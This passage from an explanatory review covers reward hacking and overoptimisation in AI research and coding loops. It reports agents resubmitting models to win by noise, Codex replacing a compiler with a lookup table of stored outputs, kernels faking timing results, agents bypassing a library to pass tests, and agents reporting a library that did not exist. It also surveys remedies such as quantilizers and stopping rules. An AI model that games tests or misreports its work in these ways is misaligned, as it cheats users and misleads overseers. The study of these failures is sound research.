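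A trial with Anthropic's training system and a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This trial used a different method, with a PGR of 0.78, so it doesn't show that the top method would fail at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get good enough predictions from the large model.

The project also ran into the opposite failure, a search that gets stuck. When nine agents chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. A team whose members each started from a different direction kept exploring, improved faster and reached a higher PGR. The project tried each arrangement with only one team, so part of the difference may be chance.

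### Several benchmarks and a hidden one

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study with stronger safeguards. Teams of five agents looked for training methods to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in a small language model. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). The agents handed over trained models and never saw a test question. A separate program scored each model on three to five benchmarks, averaging about 200 test cases each.

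For each benchmark, the program calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the two fractions' product. A method that fails to improve on even one benchmark scores zero.

| Method | Closed on benchmark 1 | Closed on benchmark 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
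|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 1% | 41% | 9% |
| B | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| C | 90% | −5% | 42.5% | 0% |

An ordinary average would rank method C first, although C makes the model worse on the second benchmark. The geometric mean ranks B first, because B is the only method that helps substantially on both benchmarks.

Using several benchmarks also reduces the effect of luck. Suppose 150 methods give no real improvement, and each benchmark has 200 cases and a baseline of 60%. On a single benchmark, the luckiest method would appear to close about 23% of the gap. With three benchmarks and independent errors, the best geometric mean would be about 12% and the best ordinary average about 13%. Most of the protection against luck therefore comes from using more benchmarks, while the geometric mean mainly guards against methods that do well on some benchmarks and poorly on others.

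A drawback of the geometric mean is that every method that leaves one benchmark unimproved gets the same score of zero, however well it does on the others. The agents could still make progress because they also saw the result for each benchmark. When agents worked on ten kinds of behaviour at once, Chen and colleagues instead took the geometric mean over the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. If eight out of ten improve with a geometric mean of 25%, the score is 0.8 × 25% = 20%.

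For each kind of behaviour, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. The method with the highest score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. If training had made no difference, this would happen only about once in a thousand tries. However, the hidden benchmark wasn't always very different from the ones the agents were optimising. For power seeking, it consisted of other games from one of those benchmarks.

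Optimising a single benchmark gave much less reliable results. Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection, scored on only one benchmark, and then tested the winning method on three others. The last figure in the table comes from their chart of these results.

| Prompt-injection benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (the one optimised) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
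| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The method transferred fully to one unseen benchmark and not at all to two. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), three teams each optimised a different benchmark. All three improved their own score, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling error is too small to explain a gain of 70%, so the methods had really improved on the benchmark they were optimising, but that benchmark covered only part of the problem.

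### How far to trust the best of 150

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks that the agents optimised. Chen and colleagues warn that each figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and therefore too high. This bias matters most in their comparison with 28 human researchers, whose ideas scored lower. Each researcher submitted one to three ideas and could not revise them after seeing a score.

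Some agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved this kind of resubmission. Resubmitting got a method into the top three of its leaderboard only once, and no other form of cheating did. Scoring each model once, or averaging repeated scores, would remove the incentive to resubmit.

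An independent audit suggests that the last part of the rise in score brought little benefit. In this audit, Petri, a language model invents conversations that might provoke the bad behaviour and rates the worst response from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different positions on two leaderboards.

| Audit rating | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
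| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle. Luck among the top scores could produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that the benchmarks can't bring about further improvement or that such small models can't become much safer. They treat the pattern as an open question because it rests on four methods for each behaviour.

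Sampling error also weakened one of the safeguards. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, which they measured with three further tests. One of these, IFEval, checked how well the model followed instructions using 200 prompts, too few to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods' IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. Ten falls out of ten are very unlikely to be chance, even though no single fall was significant. A noisy safety check can therefore miss a real loss repeatedly, and a loop that rewards only the main score does nothing to prevent that loss.

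Giving the agents different starting points helped in the weak-to-strong study but not on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues ran seven jailbreak teams of each of three types: those that started with five different human ideas, with one shared idea or with none. The final scores were similar. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, as the agents again settled on one family of ideas. This is firmer evidence than the earlier comparison of two teams, but it comes from a different task.

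In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The search used Petri for scoring, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test, and the 65% is again the highest score selected from many attempts.

### A holdout scored once, after the search

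Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, applied the same kind of loop outside machine learning. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* adapts Karpathy's autoresearch to forecasting economic growth in the euro area. The plan is a program that combines the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into one. A simple average of such predictions is known to be hard to beat.

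Shin ran three separate searches with a total of 661 experiments, and the loops kept 149 of them. They kept a revision only if it lowered the forecast error on the same 65 quarters, from late 2000 to 2016. The instructions encouraged the agent to combine earlier near-misses when it ran out of ideas, which is a milder form of the voting trick. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, and scored the final programs on it once.

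| Forecast error relative to the simple average (below 1 is better) | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best earlier method on the search data | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

All three programs did better on the search data than they did later. The second cut the error by 49% on the search data but only 19% later. The third became worse than the simple average. Two of its earlier versions scored about 0.87 on the search data and between 1.00 and 1.02 on the holdout. The agent's later additions, chiefly a blend with a second method, lowered the search error but raised the holdout error.

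The holdout covers only 36 quarters, so none of the programs' differences from the simple average on it is statistically significant. When Shin rebuilt the dataset with revised growth figures, the third program's relative error fell from 1.089 to 0.962, while the other two programs' errors barely changed. The economy also changed after 2016, most drastically during the pandemic in 2020, so some of the decline in performance may reflect new conditions rather than overfitting.

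A holdout like this can give an unbiased estimate only once. If Shin had responded to the third program's failure by rewriting the instructions and searching again, the 36 quarters would have become part of the search. Even the first estimate may be biased, because the language model may have learned about those years in training and favoured methods that suited them. Testing on growth figures published after the model's training would rule this out, but with only four quarters a year, collecting enough of them takes a long time.

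## Programs refined against an incomplete set of tests

More test cases reduce sampling error, but only for the kinds of case the test set already contains. Developers who use coding agents often run into this limit. They give the agent a written specification and automated tests, and the agent revises its program until the tests pass. Even if every test is correct, the tests may check only part of the specification.

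### A database that passes every test

Suppose an agent builds a small database whose specification lets users combine features freely. The tests cover three of them. JOIN links two tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. The agent writes separate code for each feature, and every test passes. Then a user asks which departments have an average salary above 50,000:

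```
SELECT departments.name, AVG(employees.salary)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING AVG(employees.salary) > 50000
```

The query fails because the GROUP BY code looks for columns only in the first table, and the department names are in the second. Every GROUP BY test used a single table, so none of them could reveal the fault.

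If 40% of users' queries combine features in this way, the score U is 100, the outcome value V is 60 and the scoring error X is 40. Another 10,000 GROUP BY tests on single tables would leave X at 40, but one test that groups joined tables would expose the fault. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as features are added. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 triples, while 20 form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

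### SpecBench

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much agents' programs suffer from missing tests of this kind. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a specification, some starter code and visible tests of single features. Hidden tests then check whether the features work in combination. The measure is

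gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

This estimates X, with the hidden pass rate standing in for V. A reference program passes both sets of tests in every task.

The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, running models from late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly all scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its GROUP BY code could not find columns that came from a join, the same fault as in the example above.

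Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, or about eight points per doubling. The relationship is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of ways in which features can interact. Sparser testing may also contribute, because the number of visible tests did not grow with the programs:

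| Length of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

Models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, but no model's gap was zero. The visible scores did not reflect this difference between models.

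A test set can also leave out invalid inputs. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against more than 900 test programs, all valid C. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and it handled combinations of features well. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice.

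This result also makes the benchmark's own figures harder to interpret. Of the 299 hidden tests for compilers, 61 use invalid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never reported an error would have a gap of about 20 points, even though all its features worked together.

### Three loops compared on hidden tests

Zhao and colleagues ran the agents in three kinds of refinement loop:

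- AIDE, a tree search, keeps many versions of the program and extends the most promising one by fixing it, improving it or drafting an alternative.
- Linear revises the latest version at every step and returns the last one.
- Autoresearch, modelled on Karpathy's project, also follows a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score.

None of the three loops was best for every agent. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex got its highest hidden score with tree search and its largest gap with Autoresearch. For OpenCode, tree search produced the largest gap, and both single chains did better than tree search on the hidden tests. All three loops use the same visible tests to guide refinement, so none can directly favour programs whose features work together.

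More steps did not close the gap either. The average gap over the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew. The gap can grow even while programs improve, whereas overoptimisation requires the hidden score to fall. For example, if the visible score rises from 60% to 100% and the hidden score from 50% to 70%, the program is better although the gap has grown from 10 to 30 points.

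In one run, Codex was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a table. The program it wrote looked up each input in the table and returned the stored output. The tree search had already found a genuine compiler, but it chose the lookup table because the table scored better on the visible tests.

| Candidate | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
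|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

### Fast kernels that don't speed up training

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier paper by the same researchers presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, studied programs that an agent optimises for performance. Most of the tasks involved GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip. The agents saw how fast a kernel ran by itself, and the researchers then measured how fast a full model trained with the kernel built in. They also used ten algorithmic problems, such as scheduling and packing, in which the agents saw scores on only some test cases.

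The paper counts a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithmic ones were reward hacking. The algorithmic figure partly reflects sampling error, because the visible cases were a small part of the full set. The kernel tests had a gap in coverage. A kernel can be fast in isolation by handling only the array sizes in the test or omitting the gradients that training needs.

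On the kernel tasks, the figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper describes each of these numbers as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a real one, which may be why 57.8% is below the overall 73.8%. Some of the rise is expected because a kernel can't count as hacked until it has a visible gain, and more kernels reach that point in a longer search. The increase therefore doesn't show that the agents lost real gains they had already made.

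The paper's definition of reward hacking can also include legitimate speedups. Suppose an operation takes up 2% of training time and an agent makes it 1.5 times as fast. Training then speeds up by only 0.7%. If the timing measurements have a standard error of 1%, about a quarter of them will show no improvement, and the definition would count those results as reward hacking.

### Asking the agent to review its own gains

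The same paper tested self-review as a remedy. During a review, the agent saw the history of its code changes and scores and had to judge whether it was exploiting the test. If it judged that it was, later prompts included a warning. Reviews happened either at random or whenever the visible score reached a new best.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernels hacked | Algorithmic problems hacked |
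|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% did not, which is hard to explain, so the result may be a fluke. Reviewing every new best gave the lowest rate for kernels and the highest for algorithmic problems. This may be because a reviewer can often see a kernel's shortcut in its code, but can't tell from a scheduling program's code that it did well on the visible cases by luck. The algorithmic results also come from only ten problems.

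A refinement loop can use hidden scores to filter changes. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another. They kept a rewrite only if the programs the new agent produced scored better on hidden data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had a better visible score than the agent they would have replaced, so a loop that relied on visible scores would have accepted them.

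The team then tested the agents on 38 kernel cases that hadn't been used in the selection. The original agent hacked the reward in 21 cases (55%) and the final one in 12 (32%). Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites caused the drop, and their rates aren't comparable with the workshop paper's because the two studies defined reward hacking differently. The loop had selected on the hidden scores, so the team used four outside benchmarks as held-out tests. On these, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years.

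A program can also block known shortcuts directly. The kernel-writing system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) inspects each candidate's code before compiling it and rejects any that tampers with the timing functions. It also isolates the reference program's output, because a kernel that reserves memory and writes nothing to it may otherwise return the correct answer left there by the reference run. The system's prompts discourage cheating too, but its developers don't rely on them to prevent it.

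### Exploits, inability and faulty tests

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, and the workshop paper uses a similar rule. *Countdown-Code* (2026) rejects this inference because ordinary programming errors can also make a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. It counts a solution as hacking only if a language model that reads the code finds values copied from the tests or fixed answers designed to pass them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, likewise found that a language-model judge detected clear cases of cheating very well and that hidden tests added little. A gap of zero doesn't prove honest work either, since a program that fails every test has no gap.

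Much of the SpecBench gap looks like it comes from inability. Weaker models had larger gaps and produced more programs whose features worked only in isolation, while deliberate exploits were rare. Agents also fall short when there are no visible tests to exploit. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., May 2026) gave nine models only a program and its documentation and asked them to rebuild it. None fully succeeded on any task, and the best model passed 95% of the hidden tests on only 3% of tasks. SpecBench has no condition without visible tests, so it can't show how much of the gap those tests caused.

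Inability can also lead to exploits. *Kevin* (2025), which describes the training of kernel-writing models, reports that a small model often copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel. When a model can't write a correct kernel, faking one may be the only way to earn a reward. The lookup table fits this explanation, since the genuine compiler had passed only 53% of the visible tests. But inability explains only why Codex might have needed a shortcut. No honest reading of "write a compiler" leads to a table of stored answers, which suggests intent. The database does not, and Zhao and colleagues say its fault was not deliberate, although they count it as reward hacking.

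Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. This helps to show whether agents fail because they cannot combine features or because they lack feedback. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could combine features once the tests required it. But this task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop corresponds to about three of them. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, probably because the agents found those combinations too difficult.

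Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied repairs to real open-source software using models from 2024 and early 2025. A language model wrote a test from each bug report, and a second step revised the repair until it passed that test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision made 22 initially failing repairs pass the generated test, but 14 of them failed the project's own hidden tests. When the model was told only whether the repair passed and could not see the generated test, 13 of 18 repairs still failed the hidden tests. Even when the model could see the project's tests for the bug, 13 of the 223 repairs that passed them broke something else in the software.

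Some programs fail hidden tests because the tests demand details the task never mentions. Aggarwal (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for such tests. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, from which Ahmed and colleagues took their problems. Relaxing the tests on flagged tasks allowed 61% of 2,186 failed repairs to pass. Some of the 14 repairs that seemed overfitted may therefore have been correct. SpecBench's reference programs pass its hidden tests, but its specifications may still omit details that the tests require.

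*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that visible tests can change what a capable agent builds. The researchers asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 to recreate an interactive data table as a library of components that other developers could reuse. A library does nothing until a page uses it, so the 222 tests ran against a demonstration page. A correct library would pass them all, but so would a page that implemented the table itself and ignored the library.

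| | Agent had no tests | Agent used the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 11 |
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 |
| Runs in which the page bypassed the library for at least one major function | 0 | 7 |

In a twelfth run, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a genuine library that passed 161.

The seven runs are hard to explain by a lack of ability, since agents without the tests built real, if incomplete, libraries every time. Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because every test was accurate and the agents never saw the test code. The agents still overfitted to the metric, since the tests didn't check where the working code was. The tests would have helped someone who only wanted the page, but could have left someone who needed the library with nothing to reuse.

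Ma and colleagues leave open whether the agents knew what they were doing. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it knew. But several final reports described a complete library that didn't exist, and the agents may have believed those reports. In one case, the whole product was a single 1,758-line file with no library.

Ma and colleagues exposed the libraries that were present but unused by disabling the library code for resizing columns and rerunning the 29 resizing tests. Twelve tests failed in a run with a working library, while all 29 still passed in a run where the page bypassed the library.

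## Stopping early, searching less hard and renewing the score

When an evaluator leaves something out, the best fix is to add it, but often nobody knows what is missing. A developer can still limit how hard the loop optimizes the faulty score, or retrain the evaluator on the plans the search finds. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from simulated agents and language models' answers, and little of it concerns written plans.

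### A stopping rule for trained agents

If the outcome value rises and then falls, the loop should stop at the peak, but finding the peak usually requires measuring the outcome value. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires only a limit on how far the score can differ from the goal. The stopping rule applies to policies, which are an agent's rules for choosing actions.

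A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a region with flat sides. The score is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so it rises fastest in one fixed direction. The outcome value also has a direction in which it rises fastest, and the angle between the two directions measures how wrong the score is. At 0°, the score ranks all policies correctly.

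Training moves the point in the direction of the score until it reaches a side of the region, and then along that side. If the angle is less than 90° and training starts inside the region, the outcome value rises on the first stretch. Once the path has to turn, it may fall. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop before the first step for which

score gained per unit of distance < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain per unit

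Suppose the score rises fastest due east, by one point per unit of distance, and θ is 30°, so the limit is 0.5. The path runs east, hits a side and turns 70° towards the north. Each unit of distance now adds only cos 70° = 0.34 points, so the rule stops training. Continuing would have lowered the outcome value by 0.17 per unit if that value rises fastest 30° south of east, but raised it by 0.77 per unit if it rises fastest 30° north of east.

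The rule guarantees that the outcome value never falls, whichever direction within θ is the right one. If the gain per unit of distance shrinks steadily as training continues, the rule also stops at the point on the training path with the best worst case. Otherwise it may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents a fall. The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, so the theorem is the version to implement.

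Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on randomly generated problems, such as finding a path through a grid. The outcome value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But agents using the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The angle θ is hard to know. If the developer in the example had assumed 15°, the limit would have been 0.26, training would have continued, and the outcome value could have fallen. If the assumed θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, which brings back some of the work of measuring the outcome value.

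### Finding the right number of drafts

A loop that keeps the best-scoring of n drafts is easier to analyse, because the only question is how large n should be. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, answers it with a sample of drafts for which someone has measured both the score and the outcome value:

1. Replace each score with its rank u, the share of drafts that score lower.
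2. Record the outcome value v(u) at each rank.
3. Find the n at which one more draft no longer changes the expected outcome value.

The best of n drafts has rank u with probability density n × u^(n−1). The expected outcome value is therefore the integral of v(u) × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, and at a peak its derivative with respect to n is zero:

∫ v(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

For example, suppose a plan's outcome value equals its rank, except that the top 5% of plans exploit a bug and are worth 0. The expected value is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1), and the equation gives n = 3.9.

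| Drafts (n) | Expected outcome value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks draft i at random with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score of i). With λ = 0 every draft is equally likely, and with a very large λ the method almost always picks the top draft. HedgeTune raises λ until a higher rank no longer goes with a higher outcome value among the drafts that the method picks.

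To test this, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between score and true reward for the top 5%. With about 50 or more answers, soft best-of-n with the right λ achieved 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, as Gao and colleagues had. Where overoptimisation occurred, a well-chosen λ kept the true reward from falling after its peak. λ = 0 worked best when the score conflicted with the true reward throughout.

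Results for robots are weaker. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions on 60 cases. The benefit was modest because no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

### More than one peak

The expected outcome value can have more than one turning point as the number of drafts grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one, whatever the relationship between rank and outcome value. Suppose the bottom half of plans by score are worth 0, the next 40% are worth 1, the next 9.9% are worth 0 and the top 0.1% are worth 1. The expected value rises to 0.61 at three drafts, falls to 0.05 at 45 and rises again to 0.99 at 5,000. HedgeTune's equation holds at a trough as well as at a peak, so solving it could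 return the worst number of drafts.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the missing condition. It proves that the expected value can't have more turning points than the curve of outcome value against rank. If that curve rises to one peak and then falls, so does the expected value, and it is optimal to stop at the first draft that adds nothing.

The calibration sample also has to include the plans that the search will find. The best of 64 drafts comes from the top 1% of plans nearly half the time, but a sample of 100 plans contains only about one plan from that group. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of drafts measured. A defect in the top fraction δ of plans is almost undetectable until the loop tries about 1/δ drafts.

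Gui and colleagues chose limits on n using half the data and checked them on the other half. In public collections with 32 answers per question, overoptimisation was rare and occurred only in code generation, where the limits helped. Gui and colleagues also caused a failure deliberately by giving a reward model the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. The best number of answers fell from 64 to 4, and with 256 answers accuracy was six percentage points below the peak.

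A method from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, needs no measured outcomes. It applies to problems whose answers are right or wrong. The loop fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. If the wrong answers vary more, the best of them eventually catches up with the best right answer, at roughly

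n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means differ by 1.5 points and the standard deviations by 0.5, this is about 90 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.75, it is about seven. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the best n. It also assumes that right answers score higher on average, so it doesn't help when an evaluator gives wrong answers higher average scores.

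### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits harm even if nobody knows where the evaluator is wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises the idea in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a person might write, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction p. With p = 0.05, a loop could draft 100 plans and pick one at random from the five with the highest scores.

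The guarantee follows in three steps, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out formally:

1. A plan outside the top fraction has no chance of selection. A plan inside it becomes 1/p times as likely as before, because the same plans now share all of the probability.
2. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it was among ordinary plans.
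3. Expected harm is the sum of each plan's harm multiplied by its probability. If harm is never negative, this sum can grow by a factor of at most 1/p.

In an earlier example, one plan in 1,000 was defective, with an inflated score and an outcome value of −5. A quantilizer with p = 0.05 chooses a defective plan at most 0.001/0.05 = 2% of the time. Ordinary plans in the top 5% have an average outcome value of about 1.46, so its expected outcome value is 0.98 × 1.46 − 0.02 × 5, or about 1.3.

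| Top fraction (p) | Chance of choosing a defective plan | Expected outcome value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.55 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.18 |
| 5% | 2% | 1.33 |
| 2.5% | 4% | 1.40 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.22 |
| 0.2% | 50% | −1.31 |

Taking the best of n drafts also has a guarantee of this kind, since it makes no plan more than n times as likely as it would be in a single draft. The best of 20 drafts has the same 2% risk of a defect, but its expected value is only 1.2. For a given limit on worst-case expected harm, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected value. If the developer knows only the average harm of ordinary plans, all of that harm could lie in the plan whose probability the strategy raises by the largest factor, so the worst case depends on that factor. A quantilizer keeps it low by raising the probability of every plan in the top fraction equally.

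The table also shows that p still matters. A developer who knows how often ordinary plans go wrong, and how much harm results, can choose p to keep expected harm tolerable. Finding the p that gives the best plans requires more information about the outcomes.

### Where the guarantee fails

A quantilizer relies on ordinary plans being mostly harmless. In Wahi's example of an evaluator that overrates the most common plan, half of all first drafts are the same worthless plan, which gets the highest score. A quantilizer with p = 0.5 would choose that plan every time. By the theorem, expected harm would at most double, but a single random draft would have been better.

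Repeated use is a more serious problem for refinement loops. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The earlier example of review meetings shows why. Only one fresh draft in 10 billion contains all ten meetings, but if one revision in ten adds a missing meeting, a quantilizer with p = 0.1 will choose such a revision every time and reach that useless plan after ten rounds. Each round multiplies the plan's probability by at most 10, so ten rounds can multiply it by 10 billion. To keep the original guarantee, the loop would have to make the finished plan at most 10 times as likely as it would be in a fresh draft.

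The third step of the proof also assumes that harm is never negative. Carey considers what happens if some plans are better than their scores suggest, which can hide the harm in others when ordinary plans are averaged. Suppose ordinary plans fall short of their scores by one point on average. With p = 0.05, the average shortfall among selected plans can't exceed 20 points if no plan is ever better than its score. If plans can be up to 10 points better, the limit rises to 210. If there is no limit on how much better they can be, the proof doesn't limit the average shortfall.

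Carey also trained simulated agents on human demonstrations of three tasks: driving a car up a hill, hopping on one leg and playing pinball. In each task, an agent that maximised the faulty score got a poor true score, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with p = 0.01 was much better at hopping than an agent that only imitated the demonstrations, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

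### Penalties for distance

Developers who train language models usually apply a softer restraint. They subtract a penalty from the score that grows with the distance between the trained model's output and the original model's:

average score − β × KL divergence

A larger β keeps the model closer to its ordinary output. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this constraint can fail completely when the scoring error is heavy-tailed. The model can then get an arbitrarily high average score while staying extremely close to the original model, even though its outputs are no better on average.

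The model does this by producing ordinary output nearly all the time and, very rarely, an output whose score is far too high. Suppose the chance that an ordinary output scores above t is 1/t^2.5. To add at least 10 points to the average score, the model can produce outputs scoring above t 10/t of the time. The last column gives the distance for an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t).

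| Score of the overrated outputs (t) | How often the model produces them | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.83 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.12 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

With the power-law tail, the penalty vanishes as the overrated outputs become more extreme, so raising β doesn't help. With the exponential tail, the distance stays near 10. The KL divergence is an average over all outputs, so even an enormous change in the probability of a very rare output barely affects it. In the last row, the overrated outputs have become 10 billion times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with p = 0.05 would have made them at most 20 times as likely.

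Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises the average outcome value without limit if the error and the outcome value are independent and both light-tailed, and the outcome value has no upper limit.

The negative result shows that bad solutions exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the distance would more likely both keep growing. They also tested two open-source reward models for heavy tails, using random text, ordinary answers and a search for text with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, although independence probably doesn't hold. A developer can rule out this particular failure by capping the score, because no output can then raise the average by an arbitrary amount.

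### Some pressure is better than none

Despite these failures, a faulty score can still be useful, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, an agent chooses among a finite number of policies using a score that contains very little information about what its designer wants. Fully maximising such a score can lead to catastrophic results. But their "Goldilocks' Law" states that for any amount of information, however small, there are a score and a level of search pressure that give a better expected outcome than any policy chosen without information.

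The theorem has two main conditions:

- The restraint must be a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best policies it could choose without any information.
- There must be some chance that these policies differ in their true value, because otherwise a score couldn't help to choose between them.

If the agent weights each policy's probability by e^(λ × score), then as λ rises from zero, the average outcome value at first changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and outcome value among ordinary policies. When that covariance is positive, a little pressure on the score (a small enough λ) improves the average outcome, even if a larger λ would be disastrous.

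The theorem guarantees only that some suitable score exists, so a particular score may still fail. In Wahi's example with five plans, the covariance among first drafts is 0.10 for the evaluator that overrates rare plans and −0.03 for the one that overrates the most common plan. With the second evaluator, even slight pressure makes the result worse. The theorem also doesn't help find the right λ, which still requires measurements like HedgeTune's.

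### Retraining the evaluator

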